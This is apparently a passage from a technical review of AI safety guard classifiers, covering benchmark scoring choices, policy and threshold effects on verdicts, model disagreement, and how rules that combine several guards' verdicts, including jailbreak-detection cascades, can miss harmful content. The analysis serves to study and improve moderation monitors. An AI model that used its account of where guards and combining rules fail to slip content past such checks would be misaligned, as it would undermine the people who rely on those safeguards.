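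Most of these comparisons convert each system's native output into one of two classes, and how they convert it can determine the result. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 downloadable classifiers on 79,331 items and found recall between 16% and 84%. The top performer, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and they counted "controversial" as unsafe.

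| How "controversial" counts | Recall | Precision | Rank by recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% | 1st of 14 |
| As safe | 46.8% | 89.1% | 10th of 14 |

The model's answers are the same in both rows. A third class is useful to operators who can send controversial cases to a person, or who allow more on a site for adults than on one for children. Harsh and colleagues argue that it gives an operator nothing to act on, because a live system must either block content or allow it.

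The conversion also put classifiers built for quite different tasks on one scale. PoliteGuard, made by Intel, judges politeness, and Harsh and colleagues counted "impolite" as unsafe. With that conversion, PoliteGuard caught 59% of the unsafe items, compared with 33% for Llama Guard 4. But only 57% of the items PoliteGuard flagged were unsafe, which is hardly better than flagging at random because 55% of the whole benchmark was unsafe.

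About 85% of the items in this benchmark, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts. Harsh and colleagues labelled these items unsafe if any of seven Perspective API scores was above 0.5. On these items, the benchmark therefore measures how well a guard agrees with Perspective, a classifier whose scores have changed over time. The labels also depend on the cut-off, since raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 would reduce the unsafe share of the benchmark from 91% to 24%.

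Differences between what guards and datasets count as harmful weaken Harsh and colleagues' warning that some widely used guards miss up to 75% of harmful content. Llama Guard 4 caught over 90% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets written to test AI safety, but only 22% of the unsafe items from RealToxicityPrompts. Many of those items involve profanity or insults, and Llama Guard has no category for profanity. Harsh and colleagues also evaluated only prompts, but their labels for RealToxicityPrompts average the scores of a prompt and its continuation. A harmless prompt could therefore be labeled unsafe because of text the guard never saw.

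The same guard can have very different error rates on different benchmarks. In Safety-Flag, WildGuard missed 11% of harmful items and flagged 13% of harmless ones. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, it missed 26% of harmful items, and its published scores imply that it flagged about a third of harmless ones.

Artificial Analysis was more open about these choices in its 2026 benchmark, produced in partnership with NVIDIA. It says it did the analysis independently, but four of the 15 models it tested are NVIDIA's. It ran them on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat (real chatbot traffic), 1,699 from WildGuard's test set and 450 from XSTest. The headline score weights each dataset equally, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one from ToxicChat. The firm found no single best guardrail, because some models caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones,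 while others did the opposite.

Artificial Analysis published all its instructions to the models, and they show that the models applied different policies. Guards with a built-in policy used their own. The firm wrote policies for guards that accept one from the operator, and these differed too. IBM's Granite Guardian had to catch jailbreak attempts, but the policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard didn't mention them. That policy also gave a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of safe content, while NVIDIA's category list includes "sexual". Two guards could follow their instructions and still return opposite verdicts on a request for such a scene, and the benchmark would mark one of them wrong.

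Reducing verdicts to "safe" or "unsafe" can hide disagreement as well as create it. If one guard flags a message as a threat and another flags it as profanity, both verdicts become "unsafe" and the guards appear to agree. Refusals can also hide disagreement. Fasching and Lelkes note that Mistral Large often declined to score sentences containing slurs. Its averages therefore leave out some of the sentences the systems are most likely to disagree on.

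### Comparing verdicts item by item

Two guards with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts on many items. In Safety-Flag, Qwen2.5 7B was right on 79.5% of items, and a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 was right on 81.5%. They disagreed on about 2% of items if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, and on about 39% if they never got the same item wrong. The actual figure can't be worked out from the published error rates, but a company choosing a second guard to back up its first would need to know it.

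Two studies compared verdicts directly. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) ran nine moderation systems on comments linked to three US news networks. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.27 for CNN, 0.25 for Fox and 0.22 for MSNBC. Nearly half of the comments were flagged by no system, and only 0.03% were flagged by all nine. The systems disagreed on most of the rest.

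The second study comes from advertising, where brand-safety services tell companies which web pages are suitable for their ads. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compares Integral Ad Science (IAS), DoubleVerify and Oracle. They disagreed on 37 of the 89 articles that all three had rated, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35. IAS passed 21 articles that Oracle rated unsafe, and Oracle passed some that IAS rated unsafe, so neither was simply stricter than the other. These services judge whether a page suits an advertiser, so the figures may not carry over to AI guardrails.

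Disagreement could be measured more directly if more studies published each system's verdict on each item. Of the main comparisons here, only Safety-Flag clearly publishes them.

| Study | Systems | Items | What the researchers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu | 13 | About 1,400 | Every verdict and the available confidence scores |
| Hartmann and colleagues | 5 | About 105,000 | Error rates for each service, and code |
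| Fasching and Lelkes | 7 | Over 1.3 million | Average scores; they kept the sentences private |
| Kang and colleagues | 19 | Over 100,000 | Scores for each guardrail, the dataset and code |
| Harsh and colleagues | 14 | 79,331 | Scores for each guard |
| Artificial Analysis | 15 | 7,232 | Average scores and the instructions to the models |

Anyone can use Hu's files to count how often two systems flagged the same items, without rerunning the models. Hu's tables compare each system with the benchmark labels, so this count would be new. But the count would describe a collection in which half the items are harmful and many of the harmless ones were chosen to sound dangerous.

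How often systems agree depends heavily on the mix of content. Majumdar and colleagues found that models agreed much more on random Bluesky posts than on posts that Bluesky had moderated or nearly moderated. Hu's error rates imply that WildGuard and ShieldGemma disagreed on at least 24% of the benchmark. At the same error rates, in traffic where only 1% of messages were harmful, that minimum would fall to about 10%, and nearly all of the disagreements would be about harmless messages.

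## How much disagreement comes from definitions?

Definitions can cause more disagreement than anything else in a broad category such as non-violent crime, but very little in a narrower one such as hate speech. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave one model several definitions of each category and compared its verdicts on the same conversations. For non-violent crime, the verdicts differed on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000, depending on the definitions compared. For hate speech, they differed on only 3 to 20 per 1,000.

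No study gives a single figure for how much disagreement comes from definitions, because the share depends on the category and the mix of content. Disagreement also has three other sources: different thresholds, differences in how models apply the same policy, and chance.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) came closest to separating these sources in one experiment. They gave four small language models a written safety policy and records of AI agents at work, and asked the models whether each record was safe or unsafe.

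| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| The policy's strictness | 32% to 71% |
| The model | 12% to 37% |
| The policy's wording, but not its meaning | Up to 10.4% beyond chance (the paper's text gives 9.1%) |
| Nothing (the same prompt, run again) | 0.7% to 6.8% |

The strict and lenient policies covered the same risks, but the strict one prohibited "any violation" and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations". The first row therefore measures the effect of changing the threshold in the policy's wording. Nearly all of the changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected under a more lenient policy.

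For the third row, three annotators confirmed that each rewritten policy kept its original meaning. Moving the exceptions from inside the rules to a separate section at the front changed 6% to 9% of verdicts for three of the models. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such effect, although 59% of its verdicts changed when the policy became more lenient.

For every model, changing the strictness changed at least three times as many verdicts as any rewording did. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the models react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". The figures for strictness are higher than they would be on ordinary material, though, because of how the sample was chosen. In about 10% of the records in ASSEBench, the main source, human labels differ between a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues deliberately made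 such records half of their main sample from it.

### Policies and thresholds

A change of policy can reverse many verdicts that were correct under the old one. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The most permissive policy counts none of the images as unsafe, while the strictest counts 59%, including a picture of a couple embracing. A perfect guard would change its verdict on 59% of the images if an operator switched between these two policies, though few real operators would choose either extreme.

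Different thresholds also cause disagreement within a single policy. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 4,000 items in which human annotators checked and corrected each item's severity rating, from benign to extreme. Half the items are benign, and the other half are spread evenly over four higher levels. A strict operator counts everything above benign as unsafe, while a loose one counts only the top two levels. The correct verdict therefore differs for a quarter of the items, even though both operators use the same severity ratings.

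Adjusting the threshold didn't make existing guards work equally well for both operators. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 19.2% lower on F1 under the loose standard than under the strict one, even after Ding and colleagues chose the best threshold for each. Some of that drop comes from F1 itself, which tends to fall when fewer items count as unsafe. A guard that caught 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones under both standards would score 0.90 under the strict one and 0.82 under the loose one.

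Operators who keep a default threshold can also get poor results. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, reports that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 achieved their best F1 scores at a threshold of about 0.1 rather than the usual 0.5.

### One model, six definitions

Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco AI Defense, which builds content moderation systems, and their study evaluates the company's own method. They argue that a short definition leaves many borderline cases open, so each model's verdicts on them depend on what it learned in training. They propose a long policy for each category, which they call a constitution. The one for harassment has over 300 lines and lists the elements that must all be present, what doesn't count, worked examples, and rulings on cases that have caused disagreement.

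One experiment measured the effect of definitions by having GPT-5.4 label 392 HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each of three categories. Four came from OpenAI, Llama Guard 3, MLCommons and NVIDIA's Aegis, and the other two were Cisco's one-paragraph definition and its long policy. The level of disagreement on harassment was between those of the other two categories, and the disputed cases included defamation of politicians and abuse presented as roleplay.

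The definitions of hate speech all centre on attacks against people for characteristics such as race or religion, so they rarely led to different verdicts. The definitions of non-violent crime differ in which offences they include, such as drug manufacture, hacking, fraud and piracy. Cisco's long policy counts piracy, for example, but Llama Guard 3's definition doesn't mention it, because Llama Guard has a separate category for intellectual property.

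Berlin and Swanda mention about 100 HarmBench requests similar to "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", which is a quarter of the conversations, so two definitions that differed only on piracy could produce about 255 disagreements per 1,000 conversations. The same difference would produce very few disagreements in traffic with few such requests.

The comparison also included labels from people. For non-violent crime, the closest match was between those labels and the long policy, so the lower figure of 209 may come from that pair rather than from two definitions. Even so, the definitions probably mattered more than the choice of model. When three models from different companies read the same long policy, they were not unanimous on 84 of every 1,000 conversations about non-violent crime. For hate speech the figure was 13.5, which is within the range that the definitions produced,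 so the choice of model mattered about as much as the definition.

### Separate labels for intent and content

Cisco's long policies also split each category into two labels. "Intent" records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and "content" records whether harmful material appeared anywhere in the conversation. A guardrail that returns one label combines the two, so someone reading its verdict can't tell which it found.

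| Intent | Content | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A user asked for something harmful and the model refused |
| No | Yes | Harmful material appeared after a harmless request, for example in a document that the system retrieved |
| Yes | Yes | The system produced or passed on what the user wanted, unless the material came from the user |
| No | No | The conversation was harmless, although it may have discussed the subject |

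A user who asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a colleague shows harmful intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a forum thread may have no such intent, but the summary could repeat abuse from the thread. The operator of a public chatbot might act only on harmful content, while a company's security team might want to see every case of harmful intent. WildGuard's separate labels for requests and replies come close to this distinction between intent and content, but Cisco's labels cover the whole conversation, including retrieved documents and tool results.

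Models may struggle to distinguish such labels. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) asked four models to judge texts separately for offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. The models often gave the same answer for intent and instructions when the correct answers differed. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 identified 94% of the comments with offensive wording but only 33% of those with harmful intent.

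The labels treated as correct answers in this test are uncertain. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. On one dataset, these labels matched labels adapted from the original human ones 86% of the time for wording, but only 75% for intent and 70% for instructions. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be due to wrong labels. A separate check with human annotators gave the labels more support.

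Berlin and Swanda measured how often models agreed on each label, but that doesn't test whether a model can distinguish the two labels. Two models could agree well on both labels even if each assigned them based on its general impression of a conversation.

### Longer policies and disagreement between models

Berlin and Swanda next held the policy fixed and compared models. For each category, they sampled 1,200 conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. Because harm is rare, they included in each 1,200 sample 200 conversations that Cisco's system already suspected of being harmful, then weighted the results to match normal traffic. Six models labelled every conversation twice, once with Cisco's paragraph and once with its long policy.

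The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about intent. The first number is for the paragraph, and the second is for the long policy.

| Model | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
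| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 0.9 |

Disagreement about both intent and content fell for every model in every category. The study's headline figure, a 57-fold reduction, comes from GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment. Gemini's disagreement about hateful content fell only from 2.5 to 1.7, well within the margin of error. Under the long policy, GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed with Opus more often than any other model did in all three categories. Nearly all of these disagreements occurred because Nano flagged something the policy excludes, such as abuse of a fictional character.

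Part of the improvement probably comes from flagging less. If two models each flag one conversation in 1,000, they can disagree on at most two. With the one-paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 and Opus disagreed about harassing content in 47 conversations per 1,000, so together they flagged at least 47. Cisco's own system marked only about 9 per 1,000 as possible harassment. Under the long policy, models should flag harassment only when every required element is unambiguously present, which would remove many flags and the resulting disagreements. In one part of the study, only 16 conversations counted as harassment under that policy. The disagreement rates don't show how many flags the models shared, and with so few positive cases, any estimate of that overlap would also be uncertain.

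Cisco also uses disagreement between models to write its policies. When models disagree, an AI agent traces the cause to a section of the policy and drafts a change, which a person accepts or rejects. The researchers kept HarmBench and WildChat out of this process, so the policies weren't fitted to the test conversations. But they were still designed to reduce disagreement between models, which is what the study measures. Cisco hasn't released the policies, so outsiders can't repeat the test with them.

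Independent research also suggests that clearer rules reduce disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods borrowed from law. The first is to rewrite ambiguous rules, as a government agency clarifies a statute. The second is to tell models how to interpret the rules, as legal conventions guide judges. Both methods made a panel of models significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat.

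### Three people and three models

Berlin and Swanda also had three human annotators and three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) read the same long policies and label intent in the HarmBench conversations. The table shows how often each group's labels were not unanimous.

| Category | People, per 1,000 | Models, per 1,000 | Approximate number of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 | 17 and 15 |
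| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 | 118 and 33 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 | 9 and 5 |

The models were more consistent than the annotators in all three categories, but the gap for harassment was only about two conversations. The large gap for non-violent crime may come mostly from piracy. Cisco's policy lists piracy as a crime, yet three of the four annotators didn't flag the request to download a film, and the researchers count 100 similar cases. If the annotator who did flag them was one of the three in this comparison, piracy could explain up to 100 of the 118 split votes. In that case, correcting the annotators' instructions on piracy might have removed most of the gap.

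Berlin and Swanda argue that policies this long exceed what people can keep in mind. That may be true, but the annotators also had a different task from the models. The models judged one category at a time, while the annotators tended to choose a single best category for each conversation and ignore the others. For example, they filed some crimes only under "financial harm". Asking annotators about one category at a time would be a fairer test.

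Labels can also be consistent but wrong. The first version of Cisco's harassment policy excluded political criticism of public figures, and it missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench. Of its 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Several models could have followed this policy perfectly and agreed with each other, yet still missed cases that every annotator recognised. After several revisions, the policy still missed 48%.

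### Same rules, different readings

Even with the long policies, the three strongest models disagreed 191 times on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked some of these cases by hand and found most of them ambiguous, with each model citing a different part of the same policy. One user asked, "how do people smoke meth?" GPT-5.4 classified this as a request for help with drug use, while Opus classified it as a request for information. The policy treats a similar question about pirating software as informational, but doesn't specify whether the same applies to a more dangerous subject.

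Majumdar and colleagues studied this kind of disagreement by giving several models Bluesky's moderation policy, which they divided into 177 rules. Specific rules about what each label covers roughly halved the models' flagging rates on random posts and made most pairs of models agree more. Adding only the principles behind the policy had little effect on agreement. Both results fit Cisco's finding that detail matters, but the lower flagging rates suggest that some of the added agreement also came from flagging less.

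Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, had an AC1 of 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had moderated. With 11 possible labels, that means they chose different labels for about one post in five. In many of these cases they chose neighbouring labels, such as "sexual" and "porn", but in some, one model chose "rude" and the other chose no label.

The researchers then prompted each model to quote the rules behind its verdict. When Gemma and Qwen gave the same label, they quoted similar rules with similar frequency (a rank correlation of 0.82). When their labels differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. One post about the US government read, "Kill it with fire!" Gemma labelled it safe and quoted a rule that protects harsh political criticism, while Qwen labelled it a threat and quoted a rule against inciting violence. Both rules are already in the policy, so it would need to state which one takes priority,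 and making it longer wouldn't necessarily help.

These quotations are limited evidence about what caused a disagreement. The models chose them after giving their verdicts, so the quotations may be justifications rather than the real reasons. Some of the difference between the quotations also follows automatically from the verdicts, since a model that chooses "rude" will naturally quote the definition of "rude".

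People couldn't reliably settle the disputes either. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision on each disputed post and which had cited better rules. Their kappa was only 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for rules. They agreed on the better decision for 40% of the posts that one model labeled rude and the other labeled safe. The kappa for the study's original labels was 0.813, but those labels covered many easy posts. Lower agreement was likely in the later task because the researchers saw only disputed posts and could choose either model, both or neither.

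Models also disagree about longer and more general policies. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether replies complied with OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Each pair agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the spec's principles. The researchers had designed the scenarios to bring good principles into conflict, so ordinary conversations would produce far less disagreement.

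### Chance and equally accurate models

Chance can affect a verdict when developers train a model and each time it runs. The best-known evidence on training is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from small classifiers that predate current guard models. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model.

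At least two of the 35 versions gave conflicting verdicts on 34.2% of the texts, but the average pair of versions disagreed on only 8.3%. The first figure is much higher because a single dissenting version makes a text count as a conflict. On a typical contested text, about 86% of the versions gave one answer and 14% gave the other, so Gomez and colleagues overstate the uncertainty when they compare these cases to a judge flipping a coin.

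Some of the conflicts occurred on texts that human annotators had labelled unanimously, so ambiguity can't explain all of them. Conflicts were somewhat more common for anti-LGBTQ speech (35%) than for speech attacking women or men (about 30%). A company that deploys only one version wouldn't see these conflicts, because finding them requires comparing several versions.

Newer models can also be equally accurate and still disagree, a possibility that the error rates in Safety-Flag left open. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 both had an F1 score of 0.92 for separating safe from unsafe posts in Bluesky's moderated sample, but they chose different labels for about a fifth of the posts. These models come from different companies, unlike the versions that Gomez and colleagues compared, so chance in training is only one possible reason for the disagreement. Weng and colleagues found that rewording a policy also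 changed the verdicts on different cases in different models. For any two models, both verdicts changed in fewer than 20% of the cases where at least one did.

Random variation during use is easier to measure, because anyone can run the same prompt again. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) shows that some safety judges change their answers between runs even when the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's answers, is set to zero. Developers often use this setting and expect identical results. Servers group requests into batches, which can slightly alter the calculations and change the verdict when the model's scores for two verdicts are nearly equal. Averaging the results of repeated runs reduces the problem.

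Repeated runs also show how much of the disagreement between two models could be chance. Suppose that one model calls a message unsafe with probability *p*, another does so with probability *q*, and the runs are independent. The chances of disagreement are:

- two runs of the first model: 2*p*(1 − *p*)
- two runs of the second model: 2*q*(1 − *q*)
- one run of each: *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

The third is larger than the average of the first two by (*p* − *q*)², the part that comes from a real difference between the models. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini disagreed with itself 6.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.7%, an average of about 4%. The two models disagreed with each other on 12% of the records, so chance could explain roughly a third of that. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed on 37%, of which chance could again explain only about 4 percentage points.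 These estimates are approximate because the models didn't all judge the same records.

Berlin and Swanda ran each model only once per conversation and policy, so they couldn't directly measure how much its verdicts vary by chance. That variation can't have been large on WildChat, because their strongest models disagreed with each other on fewer than 3 conversations per 1,000 under the long policies. On average, a model shouldn't disagree with itself more often than that.

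## What goes wrong when software combines verdicts?

Software that combines verdicts can let harmful content through even if every guard works as designed. It can count "safe" as a vote against a harm the guard never checked for, or it can misread a verdict, for instance by treating the word "unsafe" as permission.

### Three combining rules

Under an any-flag rule, the system blocks a message if at least one guard flags it. Under a majority rule, more than half of the guards must flag it. In a cascade, the guards run in order, and each one either gives a final verdict or passes the message to the next guard.

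In an invented example, 60 of 100 harmful messages are violent and 40 are fraudulent. Guards A and B check only for violence, so they return "safe" for every fraudulent message. Guard C checks for both violence and fraud. Each guard catches 90% of the harm it covers, and the guards' errors are independent.

A majority vote of the three guards catches a violent message with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, or about 58 of the 60. It catches no fraud, because A and B always outvote C. Adding two accurate guards to C therefore reduces the number of harmful messages caught from 90 to about 58.

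If A and B recorded "not applicable" for fraud instead of "safe", C alone would decide those cases and catch 36 of the 40, raising the total to about 94. The software would have to hold a separate vote for each harm. A single "not applicable" for the whole message wouldn't work, because A can't identify fraudulent messages and can only report that it doesn't check for fraud.

False alarms also depend on the rule. Suppose each guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and half of C's false alarms are for fraud. An any-flag rule then flags 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of harmless messages. The table applies each rule to 10,000 messages, including the 100 harmful ones.

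| Rule | Violent messages caught (of 60) | Fraudulent messages caught (of 40) | Harmless messages flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard C alone | 54 | 36 | 495 |
| Any flag | 60 | 36 | 1,412 |
| Majority of all three | 58 | 0 | 72 |
| Separate majority for each harm | 58 | 36 | 295 |

The any-flag rule catches the most harm but raises about 15 false alarms for every harmful message it catches. Separate votes catch more harm than guard C and raise fewer false alarms. They still raise four times as many false alarms as the plain majority, because no other guard's verdict can override C's when C wrongly flags a message as fraud.

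The result of a cascade depends on which verdicts are final. If A goes first and its "safe" ends the process, all 40 fraudulent messages get through without reaching C. If only "unsafe" is final and every message judged "safe" goes on to the next guard, the cascade blocks exactly what an any-flag rule would block, but it stops checking a message once one guard flags it.

### Correlated errors

Guards that share training data, or that fail on the same disguises, tend to make mistakes on the same messages. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives limits for the any-flag rule that hold however the errors are related. For three guards with miss rates *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, the combined miss rate is at most the smallest of the three and at least *m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃ − 2, or zero if that is negative. The combined false-alarm rate is at least the largest of the individual rates and at most their sum.

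The table applies these limits to guards that each miss 10% of violent messages and flag 5% of harmless ones. The limits for majority voting come from a similar count. A majority vote among three guards is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same message, so if each guard misses 10% of violent messages, the vote can miss at most 15%.

| Rule and error | Lowest possible | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
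|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag: violent messages missed | 0% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Any flag: harmless messages flagged | 5% | 14.3% | 15% |
| Majority: violent messages missed | 0% | 2.8% | 15% |
| Majority: harmless messages flagged | 0% | 0.7% | 7.5% |

Assuming that guards err independently gives an estimate for an any-flag rule that is close to the worst case for false alarms but much too low for misses. If all three guards miss the same messages, the combined miss rate is 10%, which is 100 times the independent estimate. Even if only half of each guard's misses are messages that no guard can catch, the rule still misses about 5%. A majority rule can miss more than a single guard does if two guards tend to miss the same message.

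Real guards can share many errors even when they work very differently. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares a word-frequency classifier with a small neural network on the same jailbreak test. It reports that only 23% of their errors overlapped and concludes that the two fail on separate prompts. But each was wrong on only about 4% of prompts, so if their errors were independent, the overlap would have been 2% to 4%, depending on how it is calculated. The reported overlap is at least five times that.

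### Four results instead of two

Designers of access control systems, which decide who may open or change what, have long had to combine rules that don't all cover the same requests. XACML is a standard language for writing such rules. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines four possible results for a decision, each with a rough counterpart in a guardrail.

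| XACML result | Meaning in access control | Closest guardrail equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | A policy allows the request | The guard checked for this harm and found none |
| Deny | A policy forbids the request | The guard found a violation |
| NotApplicable | No policy covers the request | The harm is outside the guard's coverage |
| Indeterminate | An error or missing information prevented a decision | The guard failed or timed out |

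XACML also lets administrators choose how to combine several policies:

- Deny-overrides: one Deny is enough, as in an any-flag rule.
- Permit-overrides: one Permit is enough.
- First-applicable: the first policy that covers the request decides, as in some cascades.
- Only-one-applicable: it is an error if more than one policy covers the request.
- Deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny: the result is always Permit or Deny, so a gap or an error turns into the default.

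The standard lists no majority rule, probably because access policies are instructions. If one policy forbids a request, two policies that allow it are no evidence that the first was mistaken. But guards make errors, so counting their verdicts can be useful, as long as each guard counted covers the harm in question.

The comparison can also mislead, because a guard's "safe" looks like a Permit even for harms the guard doesn't cover. If software treats it as a Permit under permit-overrides, a "safe" from guard A would cancel guard C's correct fraud alarm. Under deny-overrides, the same mistake does no damage, because a Permit can't cancel a Deny.

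OASIS also separates the component that decides from the one that enforces the decision. A deny-biased enforcer lets a request through only if the result is Permit, while a permit-biased one stops it only if the result is Deny. The two treat NotApplicable and Indeterminate in opposite ways, so a log of decisions doesn't show whether those requests went through unless it also records the enforcer's bias. OASIS lists NotApplicable results in the standard's threat model, along with message tampering and denial of service.

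ITU-T published a newer edition of the standard, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1*, in 2024. The draft of OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* merges two separate sets of combining rules into one.

Deny-overrides hides disagreement between policies. It returns Deny whether all the policies denied the request or one denied it and five granted it. *Access Control via Belnap Logic* (Bruns and Huth, 2011) preserves this information by using a logic with four values: grant, deny, gap and conflict. A gap means that a policy has no answer, and a conflict means that the combined policies gave both grant and deny.

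Their simplest way to combine policies is to add up the information in each result:

- grant + gap = grant
- deny + gap = deny
- grant + deny = conflict
- gap + gap = gap

In the fraud example, C returns "deny" and A and B return "gap", so the sum is "deny" and the system catches the message. If A and B returned "grant" instead, the sum would be "conflict". That would be misleading because A and B never checked for fraud, but C's "deny" would still be visible.

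A system eventually has to grant or deny each request, so Bruns and Huth define wrappers that turn every gap and conflict into "deny", and others that turn them all into "grant". They also define a priority rule, under which a second policy decides only where the first has a gap. Developers who use these tools have to choose how to handle uncertain cases, whereas that choice is implicit in a two-valued system.

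This logic has no separate value for a guard that crashes. A crash would probably count as a gap, although a failed check and a harm outside the guard's coverage need different fixes. Adding up information also ignores how many guards gave each verdict, so one flag produces "conflict" whether it is set against one "safe" verdict or ten. The language can express other rules, including a majority vote, but the developer would have to write them.

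### A test of any-flag rules

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, measured the effect of letting extra signals change a verdict to "unsafe". Their small guard model labels a prompt as safe or unsafe, assigns harm categories, and names any jailbreak technique. They compared four rules on five benchmarks, using F1 scores out of 100.

| What can trigger "unsafe" | OpenAI's moderation set | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard's test set | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average |
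|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.0 |
| Safety label or harm category | 69.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
| Safety label or jailbreak technique | 70.3 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.3 |

Zaratiana and colleagues adopted the second rule because it had the best average. But the gain comes entirely from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts, so an extra flag there cannot be a false alarm. On the other three benchmarks, the average falls from 82.0 with the safety label alone to 80.6 with the second rule and 79.6 with all three signals. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would probably do better with the safety label alone.

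Adding harm categories left the average score for replies unchanged at 82.7. The HarmBench score rose by 2.1 points, and scores on the other three benchmarks each fell by less than a point.

All three signals come from a single model reading the text once, so their errors are probably more alike than those of guards from different companies. With separate guards, flagging text whenever any one of them flags it might catch more harm but also raise more false alarms.

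The model also changes the verdict on a reply to "safe" if it classifies the reply as a refusal. This rule works in the opposite direction and resembles permit-overrides. It makes sense for real refusals, but a reply that opens with an apology and then gives dangerous instructions could pass if the model misclassified it as a refusal. The comparison of rules doesn't measure how often that happens.

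### A cascade that stops too early

Majhi and colleagues used their two classifiers to build GuardChain, a cascade for detecting jailbreaks. A filter first searches for fixed text patterns. The word-frequency classifier comes next because it is cheap, and the neural network comes last because it needs a graphics processor. Each stage returns "block", "allow" or "escalate", depending on a score *s* between 0 and 1:

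- block if *s* > 0.65
- allow if *s* < 0.35
- escalate otherwise

A stage therefore escalates a prompt to the next classifier when the score is within 0.15 of the midpoint.

The researchers tested GuardChain on familiar prompts, from the same nine collections as the training data, and on unfamiliar prompts, from five collections they had held back. The unfamiliar set has 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.985. The table therefore gives missed attacks and flagged harmless prompts separately. The counts of harmless prompts that each classifier flagged on its own are calculated from the published precision and recall.

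| System | Familiar prompts: F1 | Unfamiliar attacks caught | Unfamiliar harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier alone | 0.968 | 26% | About 3 of 100 |
| Neural network alone | 0.960 | 97.5% | About 41 of 100 |
| GuardChain | 0.911 | 40% | 7 of 100 |

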